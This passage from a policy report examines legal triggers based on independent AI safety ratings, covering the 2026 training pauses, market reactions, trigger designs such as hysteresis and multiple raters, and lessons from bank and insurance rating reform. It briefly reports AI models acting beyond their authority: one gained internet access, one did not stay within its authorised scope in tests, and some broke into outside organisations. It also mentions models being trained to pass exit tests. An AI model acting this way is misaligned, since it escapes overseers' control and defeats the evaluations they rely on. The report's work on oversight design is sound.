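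Other companies have less protection. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, but it loses far more money than Anthropic and has agreed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. The companies that build data centres for these developers must finance construction before they get paid. If a suspension led a developer to cut its orders, the builders might have trouble repaying their debts.

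The damage could then spread through ordinary credit ratings, so an AI rating could set off older financial triggers even if no bank regulator had ever used it. According to GlobalCapital, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, borrowed $20 billion in the bond market in June with ratings from BBB to BBB+ or the equivalent. A downgrade of two or three notches would move its bonds below investment grade, and the rules that made insurers sell other companies' bonds would then apply to them. Some bonds backed by data centres are rated AAA, and a downgrade could raise the capital that banks must hold against them.

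### When a pause depends on a competitor

Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a safety rule in a boom. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

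Leads tend to shrink when several well-funded developers release strong models in quick succession. The policy therefore makes a pause least likely at the height of a boom, when a pause may be most useful because releases are hurried. In a slump, a rival might run out of money and fall behind, which would give Anthropic the lead that makes a pause possible. A law with the same condition would be pro-cyclical even if every rating were accurate and immediate.

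Anthropic has a reason for the condition, since a less careful developer may take the place of one that stops alone. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, the technology analyst Dan Ives argued that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. China's Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that same weekend. Luria thought that either everyone would slow down or no one would. In Zvi's reading of its S-1, Anthropic took a similar position. He understood it to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of "pacing the frontier" had to apply across the industry.

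This is an argument for a legal trigger, because a law can bind every developer in a country at once. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that audits could put responsible developers at a disadvantage if only some companies took part. But in finance, companies that lost one lender could sometimes find another, and AI investors can likewise move their money to developers outside the law's reach. A national rule might change who receives the investment more than it changes the total.

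### The pauses of 2026

Developers interrupted training or releases several times in 2026, and in one case a government order took models off the market. None of these interruptions came from a legal trigger based on an outside rating.

In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline, Fortune (2026) reported. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August after the attack on Hugging Face and moved resources to safety. Anthropic announced its own, narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model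 training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Month in 2026 | What stopped | Who decided, and why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after a Commerce Department order on foreign users | Open-ended when announced |
| August | OpenAI's training of models for deployment | OpenAI, after the July attack | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
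| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Anthropic, over security | Several weeks |
| September | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI, after a model got online | 11 days |
| September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved |

The boom continued through most of this period. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which Zvi considered slow for the company and blamed mainly on its weaker models. OpenAI paused training twice in the third quarter, but its sales growth accelerated because customers liked GPT-6. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from 2025. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July.

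These figures are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a legal trigger. The companies made their spending plans before the August pauses, and the pauses were short. More importantly, a developer that stops training can keep selling the models it already has. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave this reason when he told the Los Angeles Times that a pause would not cause a material slowdown. An order to suspend a product already on sale would test investors much more severely, because the developer would lose revenue from that product.

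Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more than its training pauses did. The company's revenue stopped growing around the end of September, just before the month it had planned to release the model. Zvi was still waiting for GPT-6.2 when he wrote about Anthropic's filing of 26 October, so neither model was on sale for most of that month. However, the Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed the reception of GPT-6.2, and customers might have disliked GPT-6.1 too, so the timing is only weak evidence that a blocked release reduces revenue.

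The Commerce Department's order is the closest case to a legally blocked release. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the order reduced the chance of Anthropic going public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. It expected any delay to come from Anthropic having to tell investors that the government could switch off its top product at short notice. Anthropic's annualised revenue still reached $65 billion in July, and before the end of the year it completed the largest public offering ever.

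So the order didn't cut Anthropic off from capital. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, and Anthropic could still sell its older models. The order was also part of a political dispute, in which the government had blacklisted the company in March over national security, and investors could reasonably have expected the two sides to settle. They might react more strongly if an IVO found that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, because that would be a judgement on the product itself.

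### How investors reacted

The best-documented market reaction followed calls for a slowdown, not an actual pause. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that on Monday morning Nvidia fell more than 3 percent, and Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5 to 6 percent. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11 percent. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public and said the company wouldn't do so in 2026.

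But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1.4 and almost 2 percent. Luria said this was because these companies buy the chips. If AI progress slowed, they could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had, so their profits would rise while their suppliers lost orders. On this view, a trigger that actually slowed frontier development could reduce investment very quickly, even though the largest investors would be in no financial trouble.

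Other bad news reached the markets the same morning. Oil was above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5 percent, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Such news tends to push most shares in the same direction, so the split between the shares of chip sellers and chip buyers is better evidence of worry about a slowdown than the fall itself. The worry didn't last. By early October Nvidia's shares had closed at a record high, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*.

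News about revenue moved the same shares at least as much. Nvidia fell 2.9 percent in October after the Financial Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at around $50 billion, below the $70 billion in earlier reports. On 4 December, after the report on GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's missed targets, Nvidia fell nearly 8 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, was down 11 percent that morning, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. However, Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also attributes Nvidia's fall to a report that the company might file its quarterly accounts late.

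Politics can have a similar effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent in November in a sell-off of AI stocks, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. This is closer to a reaction to regulation, but the limits were on data centres and were unrelated to how dangerous any model was.

These episodes show that investors reprice AI companies within a day, far faster than METR could report on the July attack. That makes it more likely that a slow trigger would take effect after a retreat had begun. The episodes don't show how large the retreat would be, because no developer had to obey Amodei's essay and, as Luria pointed out, the companies hadn't announced a moratorium on training. Falling share prices also don't necessarily mean less investment, since a company can keep building data centres while its shares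 fall.

Counting the time it takes to pass a law could make the lag even longer. The consultancy Capital Economics expects the AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to fall by more than 20 percent by year-end, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Forecasts of crashes are often wrong, but if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the first regular IVO reports might not arrive until 2029, and developers would then be dealing with rules legislators wrote during a boom.

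### Whether credible ratings would steady investment

Supporters of audits expect the opposite effect. Investors and customers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims, so the careful one spends more and gets little credit for it. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would correct this. A bank or hospital could rely on a shared assessment instead of investigating a model itself, and could point to the audit if later accused of negligence. Audits would also give insurers the data they need to cover developers, which would lower developers' cost of capital.

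The lack of trust is most visible in insurance. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers can't see which models a company runs or whether its safeguards exist, so they can't price the risk. CSIS recommends licensed IVOs as part of the remedy and argues that businesses would adopt AI faster if they could insure it.

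The argument is plausible, and critics of triggers can overlook this drawback of having no ratings. If businesses know little about a model's safety, one bad incident may lead them to abandon careful and careless developers alike. A trusted rating could lead them to abandon only the developer at fault. But this is a prediction, and several contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI models or campaign for outside verification.

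Trust in a rating also makes more decisions depend on it. Suppose 200 companies would use a certain model without insurance, and 1,000 would use it if their insurers covered it on condition that the developer had a current, favourable IVO report. If the IVO then withdraws its report, all 1,000 companies lose their cover on the same day, and most of them may stop using the model. As with AIG's collateral contracts, this would happen without any decision by a regulator. Steadier investment in ordinary times might outweigh the sharper stop if IVOs rarely had to withdraw favourable reports, but they have no track record yet for estimating how often they would.

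## Trigger designs that reduce delay and abrupt swings

A trigger that responds quickly to new ratings also responds to their errors. Suppose a law's threshold is a time horizon of 24 hours and a model's true horizon is exactly 24 hours. Suppose also that each test's error has a standard deviation of 0.48 on a logarithmic scale, as METR's interval for Mythos Preview implies. Each result is then equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. Testing twice a year would change the model's legal status about once a year on average, while testing monthly would change it about six times a year, even though the model stays the same.

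Testing less often would prevent most of these changes, but legal requirements would also take longer to change after a real increase in danger. Other design features can ease this conflict, though each has drawbacks. Nobody has tested them on a legal trigger for frontier AI, and the AI rules that use them are too new, voluntary or not yet enacted to provide evidence that they work. The evidence from bank regulation applies only by analogy, and the error rates below are calculated from stated assumptions.

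### Acting before the threshold

A safety margin starts a duty early enough to allow for capability growth during the rating delay. If capability doubles every T months and the delay is d months, the duty should start at the threshold divided by 2^(d/T). For a threshold of 24 hours, a delay of nine months and a doubling time of four months, the divisor is about 4.8, so the duty should start at about 5 hours.

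The result depends heavily on the growth forecast. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would take almost 16 months to grow from 5 hours to 24, and the duty would apply nearly seven months too early. If they doubled every three months, it would apply about two months too late.

A shorter delay allows a smaller margin, so with a delay of four and a half months, the duty could start at 11 hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, notes that addressing severe risks before deployment may take significant resources and lead time. The delay in the formula should therefore include the time needed to build safeguards.

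Measurement error calls for a further margin. If the law required 95 percent confidence that a model rated just below the starting point would not be followed by one above 24 hours during the delay, the duty would have to start at about 2.3 hours. The main drawback of a safety margin is false alarms. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR put at 2 hours 42 minutes, would fall under the duty even though its whole confidence interval was far below 24 hours.

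False alarms are hardest to justify for a finished model, because the growth formula describes a developer's next models. A large margin therefore makes more sense for a duty on the developer, such as stronger security before its next training run, than for a restriction on a finished model.

The EU already requires safety margins in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Developers that sign the code decide for themselves whether a model's risk is acceptable, but they must allow for several sources of error:

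- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- testers may not have brought out everything the model can do;
- similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past;
- users may get around the safeguards.

The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but a developer must describe and justify its margin to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks also calls for "appropriate safety margins".

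Different risks may need different margins, which is a reason to leave the number open. But this lets a developer choose a convenient forecast. With a nine-month delay, a developer that assumed a seven-month doubling time could wait until almost 10 hours, while one that assumed four months would have to act at 5 hours. The AI Office could check for this, because signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If a developer kept exceeding tiers sooner than it predicted, the office could question its margin.

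### Ratings that lapse and events that require a new one

An expiry date limits how old a rating can get, and an event trigger requires a new rating when something important changes before then. Suppose a rater tests a developer's models every six months and takes one month to produce a rating. Two months after a test, the developer gives one model much better tools. The regular schedule wouldn't produce a rating that reflects the change for another five months, but an immediate retest would produce one in a month. If the law required the new rating before the developer could sell the upgraded model, customers would never use an unrated version.

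The European Commission's code combines these approaches for developers' own assessments. A developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed version. Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

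Each developer must also review its safety framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model could be such a reason, so OpenAI's competitors might have to review their own frameworks after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The code also requires each developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for a model's safety would no longer hold, and to update its report if one of those conditions occurs.

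An event trigger doesn't help if nobody notices the event. Under the code, developers normally have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations months before the company found out, so even a two-day deadline would have made little difference.

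The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It would also let the Under Secretary order an extra IVO assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a substantial modification to a model. An IVO could choose to report more often than every six months if the risks were changing quickly. But these extra assessments would happen only if someone asked for them, whereas the EU code includes a standing commitment to an assessment before a material change.

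Developers could try to avoid the cost of retesting by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a rule requires a new rating when a single update raises a model's time horizon by 50 percent. Three updates of 15 percent each would raise it by 52 percent in total without triggering a test. The rule should therefore apply to the total change since the last rating.

#### What should apply to a model without a rating

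If ratings can lapse, the law must specify how to treat a model without a current one. If the law treats the model as safe, the developer gains by delaying the rating. If it bans the model, a shortage of raters can shut down a harmless product. A model that earned half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would bring in about $92 million a day, so a 30-day ban while waiting for a rating would cost about $2.7 billion.

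The Basel rules show how the default treatment of unrated companies can reward having no rating. A bank needs $12 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company rated below BB−, but only $8 million if the company is unrated. A company that expects a rating below BB− therefore has a reason not to ask for one.

A law could instead treat an unrated model like a closely related one that already has a rating. The EU code does something similar in an appendix included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities (apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk), and there is no other reason to think it is materially riskier. The developer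 then has lighter duties and, for example, doesn't have to provide six-monthly updates.

This doesn't work for a developer's strongest new model, which will usually score higher than any reference model. For such a model, the law could allow a limited release to vetted users until the rating arrives. The developer would earn some revenue in the meantime but would still have a reason to cooperate with the rater.

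### Several small steps instead of one

Graduated duties replace one large legal change with several smaller ones. Suppose duties that cost a developer $100 million a year all start at a rating of 24 hours. A test error that raises a rating from 23 to 25 hours then costs the developer $100 million a year. If the law instead adds $25 million a year of duties at each of four thresholds (6, 12, 24 and 48 hours), the same error costs $25 million a year.

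The lower steps also act as a safety margin. If time horizons double every four months, the first duties start eight months before developers' models reach 24 hours. But developers would cross a new threshold every four months, and each one gives them another chance to dispute or manipulate a rating. The last $25 million of duties would also start four months later than under the single threshold.

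The steps can require different kinds of action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two limits used in the UK nuclear industry. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, a regulator could require developers to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

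But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a strict rule of this kind. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those for decisions. Legislators writing a graduated law could similarly set each step at the point where a new capability would make serious harm much more likely.

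The European Commission's code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capability, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier, so they can start preparing for the next tier before the model reaches it. The FRONTIER Act's duties are also graduated, but its tiers don't depend on ratings.

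Some duties are hard to divide. Having only half of the security measures in place may not stop thieves from stealing a model, so the law may need to require the most important ones together.

### Making a duty harder to end than to start

Hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for ending a duty than for starting it, reduces how often the duty starts and stops. Suppose a duty starts at 24 hours but ends only when a rating falls below 12. For a model with a true time horizon of 24 hours, a single cut-off at 24 would end the duty after half of all tests. Twelve hours is 1.44 standard deviations below 24 (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.48), so a test would give a result below 12 only about 7 percent of the time. If the law required two such results in a row, a given pair of tests would end the duty about 0.5 percent of the time.

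The last figure assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. Part of the uncertainty in a time horizon comes from the choice of tasks, so a second test with the same tasks would repeat that part of the error. If the tests shared all their errors, the probability would stay at 7 percent. The rater should therefore use new tasks for the second test.

Frequent testing weakens the protection, but requiring two consecutive results restores most of it. With independent monthly tests, this model would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one result below 12 hours during a year, but only about a 6 percent chance of two in a row.

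Hysteresis also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a model has a true time horizon of 16 hours, but an unlucky test puts it at 25. Under a simple cut-off, the next test would end the duty about 80 percent of the time. If the result had to be below 12 hours, the next test would end the duty only about 27 percent of the time, and the chance that the next two tests were both below 12 would be about 8 percent. The law should let a developer show that the original test was faulty without having to score below 12 hours.

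Hysteresis matters most for risk ratings because safeguards can improve and then fail again. If a developer installs a new filter, the law could keep a duty in place until the filter passes two tests several weeks apart.

None of the AI rules described in this report sets a lower value for ending a duty than for starting it, but the EU's six-month wait before a developer can request reassessment and the FRONTIER Act's revenue test have a similar effect. Because the revenue test adds up 36 months of revenue, one bad quarter is unlikely to move a very large developer into a lower tier. But a fast-growing company can also stay in the lower tier for some time. For example, a company that earned $1 billion in its first two years and then $400 million a month would take ten months at the higher rate to reach $5 billion.

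By contrast, the bill's emergency orders end unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Automatic expiry is easier to justify for a suspension than for a reporting duty, because a suspension is far more burdensome. But if the Secretary does not act, an order could end while the danger remains.

### Combining several raters

A second rater can reduce missed dangers or false alarms, depending on how the law combines the ratings. Suppose each rater misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either rater is enough to trigger the law, 4 percent of dangerous models are missed and 19 percent of safe ones are wrongly flagged. If both raters must flag a model, 36 percent of dangerous models are missed and 1 percent of safe ones are wrongly flagged.

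| What triggers the duty | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's finding | 20% | 10% |
| A finding by either of two raters | 4% | 19% |
| Findings by both of two raters | 36% | 1% |
| Findings by at least two of three raters | 10% | 3% |

If either rater's finding is enough to trigger the law, a dangerous model escapes only when both raters miss it, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A safe model avoids the trigger 81 percent of the time, because both raters must clear it. Requiring both findings causes fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous models. A majority of three raters makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single rater, but the government or the developer has to pay for three assessments.

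Most models flagged under the "either" rule could still be safe. If 10 of 100 models were dangerous, two raters would flag nearly all of those 10 along with about 17 safe ones. That would be tolerable if a flag led only to an inspection. A suspension should require more agreement, unless the danger is too urgent to wait for a second rating.

Shared test suites make additional raters less useful. Suppose the two raters use the same tests and therefore make identical errors on half of the models, but independent errors on the rest. Under the "either" rule, they would miss 12 percent of dangerous models instead of 4 and wrongly flag 14.5 percent of safe ones. If they shared all their errors, two raters would do no better than one. Legislators should therefore look for raters with different methods, even if this makes their results harder to compare.

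The rule for combining ratings also affects how easily developers can game them. A developer needs one lenient rater to avoid a duty that requires both raters' findings, but two to avoid a duty that either finding can trigger. Developers could still choose two lenient raters, so assigning raters to developers would help under both rules.

Basel II already has a rule for banks to follow when rating agencies disagree. If two agencies' ratings give a loan different risk weights, the bank must use the higher weight. If there are three or more ratings, it takes the two lowest weights and uses the higher of those. With three ratings, that is the middle weight, so a single very strict or very lenient agency can't decide the result.

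The U.S. House bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The bill doesn't specify which assessment should prevail if the two differ, so regulations would have to.

A law can also combine different kinds of measurement. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both suggest using training compute as an initial filter to choose which models need closer examination. This saves testing costs, but like the rule that requires two findings, it imposes a duty only if a model meets two conditions. The model must exceed the compute threshold and then the capability threshold. Dangerous models below the compute threshold escape the duty unless officials can designate them individually, as they can in the EU. The forum says it is still an open question how to use different thresholds together.

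### Minimum duties, exit conditions and reserves

A law can also limit how much depends on a rating. Under Basel II, for example, a bank needs $1.6 million of capital for a $100 million loan even if the borrower is rated AAA. Frontier AI developers could similarly have minimum security and incident-reporting duties that apply even if they are rated well. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, however an IVO rated its safeguards.

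Minimum duties can also lead to more honest ratings. In the earlier example, the rater with 100 customers stopped checking when a good rating carried a legal advantage of $6. If minimum duties reduced that advantage to $4, the rater would earn $620 by checking and $600 by rating everyone highly, so checking would again be more profitable. However, careful developers would get less reward for their safeguards.

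Exit conditions stated in advance make a restriction more predictable. An emergency order under the U.S. House of Representatives bill must state what would end it and describe any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger. The developer can then start that work immediately, and its investors can estimate how long the restriction will last.

A developer could train its model to pass the exit test, so the order should state the required result but keep the test questions secret.

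Legislators also have to decide how often thresholds and methods can change. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended regular updates, for example every two years, to make the rules more predictable for developers. But time horizons would grow 64-fold in two years if they doubled every four months, so the chairs would also allow emergency updates with immediate effect in very rare cases.

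#### What the countercyclical buffer did for banks

Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2007–2008 financial crisis, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. During a credit boom, national authorities can require banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. When conditions worsen, they can lower the requirement to zero. Banks usually get up to a year's notice of an increase, but a reduction takes effect immediately.

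The earlier example of a bank with $2 billion of A-rated loans shows how this could help. Its risk-weighted loans were $1 billion, so it needed $80 million of capital. Downgrades in a recession then raised the requirement to $100 million. A 2.5 percent buffer would have made the bank hold another $25 million during the boom, for a total of $105 million. If the authorities removed the buffer in the recession, that capital would cover the $100 million requirement, and the downgrades wouldn't force the bank to cut lending. If they left the buffer in place, the bank would need about $131 million and would be $26 million short.

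The buffer had its first major test in the Covid crisis. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut the buffer rate from 1 percent to zero and cancelled an increase to 2 percent planned for later that year. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release. A buffer helps in a slump only if officials are willing to impose it during a boom, when banks are profitable and the danger seems remote.

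The extra lending these reductions produced is hard to estimate because governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were providing cheap funding. The crisis was also a poor test of whether the buffer offsets downgrades because, at least in France, large banks' average risk weights didn't rise significantly.

An AI law could copy the buffer's idea of saving during a boom, but it shouldn't copy the relief in a slump by relaxing safety duties, because a dangerous model is no safer when its developer loses money. Developers could pay part of their revenue into a reserve while sales were growing, then use it for audits, security staff and safeguards when sales fell. This would make them less likely to cut safeguards in a slump. A contribution of one percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been $168 million.

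The reserve would tie up money that a developer might otherwise spend on safety now. Someone would also have to decide when a slump had begun, because a fixed rule based on one company's revenue could be triggered by an unpopular product rather than an industry-wide slump.

### The features compared

| Feature | Effect on delay | Effect on swings | Effect on gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
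| Safety margin | Starts duties earlier | Little direct effect | Developers may choose convenient forecasts | More false alarms |
| Expiry dates | Limit the age of a rating | More rating changes | Developers may stall if unrated models escape duties | Regular retesting |
| Event triggers | Shorten the wait after a known change | More rating changes | Developers may split up changes or hide incidents | Extra tests and monitoring |
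| Graduated duties | Start some duties earlier | Smaller but more frequent changes | Less to gain at each threshold, but more thresholds to game | More rules to administer |
| Hysteresis | Doesn't delay the start of a duty but delays its end | Far fewer reversals | A lucky test is less likely to end a duty | Mistaken duties last longer |
| Either of two raters suffices | May start duties sooner | More false starts | One lenient rater can't block a duty | Two assessments and more false alarms |
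| Both of two raters required | Waits for the slower rater | Fewer false starts | One lenient rater can block a duty | Two assessments and more missed dangers |
| Two of three raters required | Waits for a second finding | Fewer false starts | One lenient rater can't block a duty alone | Three assessments |
| Minimum duties | Apply without waiting for a rating | Smaller changes | Less reason to buy a good rating | Less reward for careful developers |
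| Exit conditions stated in advance | Can shorten a restriction | More predictable endings | Developers may train for the exit test | Officials must define success early |
| Reserve built up in a boom | None | Softens the effect of a slump | Developers may dispute when payments or withdrawals begin | Money tied up during the boom |

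## What happens when the law stops relying on ratings

A better-designed trigger still gives a rating legal force. After the 2007–2008 crisis, governments tried to take that force away from credit ratings, and US insurance regulators went furthest in replacing them. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, because no legislature has yet had to remove a working rating trigger from an AI law. Direct evidence on AI comes mainly from the AI insurance market.

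### Removing ratings from financial rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their rules for references to credit ratings and required them to replace those references with their own standards of creditworthiness. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published non-binding principles. It asked authorities to remove or replace references to ratings wherever possible, and banks and investors to make their own credit assessments.

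The EU set a looser limit. A 2013 regulation prohibits banks, insurers and funds from relying solely or mechanistically on ratings, so a bank may consult a rating but must also make its own assessment of the borrower. The EU also aimed to delete references to ratings from its financial rules by 2020 if it could find suitable alternatives, but its bank capital rules still use ratings.

Alternatives to ratings were hard to find. Under one US proposal, a bank would have applied the same risk weight to all its securities, and most banking groups appeared to support this, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Industry Groups Suggest Changes to Regulators’ Plan To Replace Credit Ratings* (2010). The flat Basel weight in countries that don't allow ratings has a similar effect. A downgrade there can't force a bank to find more capital, but the bank also needs as much capital to lend to a safer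 borrower as to a riskier one, who pays more interest.

The Basel Committee also considered relying less on ratings, though it acknowledged that they provide valuable information, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Committee Suggests Reduced Reliance on Credit Ratings for Bank Capital Requirements*. By October 2015 it was preparing to allow ratings after all, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Likely to Allow for Use of Credit Ratings to Gauge Risk* (2015). The committee's current table of risk weights still depends on ratings.

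Ratings also survived in US insurance rules, because section 939A binds only federal agencies and the states regulate insurers. Ratings were practical in both industries because they put thousands of borrowers on one scale and the borrowers usually pay for them. A regulator that stops using ratings has to treat very different borrowers alike, trust the regulated company's own estimates, or pay someone else for estimates. State insurance regulators tried paying for estimates, but only for mortgage securities.

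### How insurance regulators replaced ratings

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the state officials who regulate US insurers. Before 2009, its rules tied the capital an insurer needed for each bond to the bond's credit rating. NAIC (2024) reports that when the housing market collapsed, rating agencies often raised their loss estimates for mortgage securities to 20 times the original, and downgraded to below investment grade nearly 70 percent of the securities they had first rated AAA. Under the existing rules, life insurers' capital charges for these securities would have risen from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion.

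A life insurers' trade group complained that rating agencies failed to distinguish securities facing a total loss from those facing a small one. In October 2009, an NAIC committee and task force voted to look for an outside firm to model the losses, PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported. Two consumer groups criticised the plan to stop relying on ratings, according to GlobalCapital's *Consumer Groups Criticize Insurers’ MBS Capital Proposal*.

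The NAIC chose two large investment managers to produce the estimates, PIMCO for securities backed by home loans and BlackRock for those backed by commercial property. The regulators paid for the work, which removed the conflict of interest that arises when a borrower pays for its own rating. The home-loan project alone covered 22,000 securities.

Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, explain how the new rule turned an estimate into a capital requirement. It starts with the security's estimated value, which is its face value minus the expected loss. The insurer compares this with the book value, the value at which it records the security in its accounts. The gap between the two, as a share of book value, determines the charge. For life insurers the steps are:

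| Gap as a share of book value | Capital charge on book value | Lowest rating with the same charge under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85% | 0.4% | A |
| 0.85% to 2.95% | 1.3% | BBB |
| 2.95% to 7.3% | 4.6% | BB |
| 7.3% to 16.5% | 10% | B |
| 16.5% to 26.5% | 23% | CCC |
| Above 26.5% | 30% | D |

Suppose an insurer has a security with a face value of $100 on its books at $60, and PIMCO expects a loss of $43. The estimated value is then $57, which is $3, or 5 percent, below book value. The insurer must hold 4.6 percent of $60, or $2.76, in capital. If the security was rated CCC, the old rule would have required $13.80. Once the insurer writes the security down to $57, the gap disappears and the requirement falls to about 23 cents.

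Basing capital requirements on expected losses is a weakness because capital is supposed to absorb unexpected ones. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, give the example of a $100 security with a 5 percent chance of paying nothing. Its expected loss is $5, so an insurer that holds it at $95 needs almost no capital, although it could lose all $95. An insurer with thousands of such risks, all unrelated, could count on losses close to the average. But mortgage securities tend to fail together when house prices drop across the country.

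#### Less capital and fewer forced sales

According to Becker and Opp, insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities were $3.73 billion by 2012, whereas the old rule would have required $19.36 billion. That is a cut of about $15.6 billion, or 81 percent. Hanley and Nikolova studied the same reform in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (2021), and Ellul, in *Paper Spotlight*, gives their estimate of the savings as $17.6 billion.

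Becker and Opp found that the new loss estimates contained some information missing from ratings and market prices but didn't predict defaults better than ratings did, so better measurement doesn't explain why the requirements fell so far. They also looked for signs that PIMCO and BlackRock had used their new role to benefit their own trading, and found none. Paying independent assessors therefore seems to have worked reasonably well, but the rule that turned their estimates into capital requirements was lenient.

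Becker and colleagues tested whether the reform reduced forced sales by examining insurers' holdings and trades from 2005 to 2015, about 5.8 million observations. They compared downgraded mortgage securities with other downgraded bonds, whose capital rules hadn't changed. After the reform, a downgrade from BBB to BB was 2.2 percentage points less likely to make a life insurer sell a mortgage security. Insurers sold at least part of about 13 percent of their holdings in an average year, so the reduction was roughly a sixth of that rate.

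Hanley and Nikolova also found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities or raise money from outside investors, and that they sold fewer corporate bonds just to record a profit. The reform therefore spared insurers some damaging sales, but also removed a reason to raise capital that could have absorbed later losses.

A second test by Becker and colleagues suggests that forced sales fell because capital requirements were lower, not because ratings had been replaced. The test compared securities just above and just below the steps in the new table. Where the charge rises from 1.3 to 4.6 percent, life insurers were 3.4 percentage points more likely to sell a security above the step. At the highest step, they were 7.8 points more likely to sell. (Property insurers mostly didn't respond.) So the cliff effect persisted without ratings. If the new estimates had required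 as much capital as the old ratings, insurers would probably have kept selling.

#### More risk

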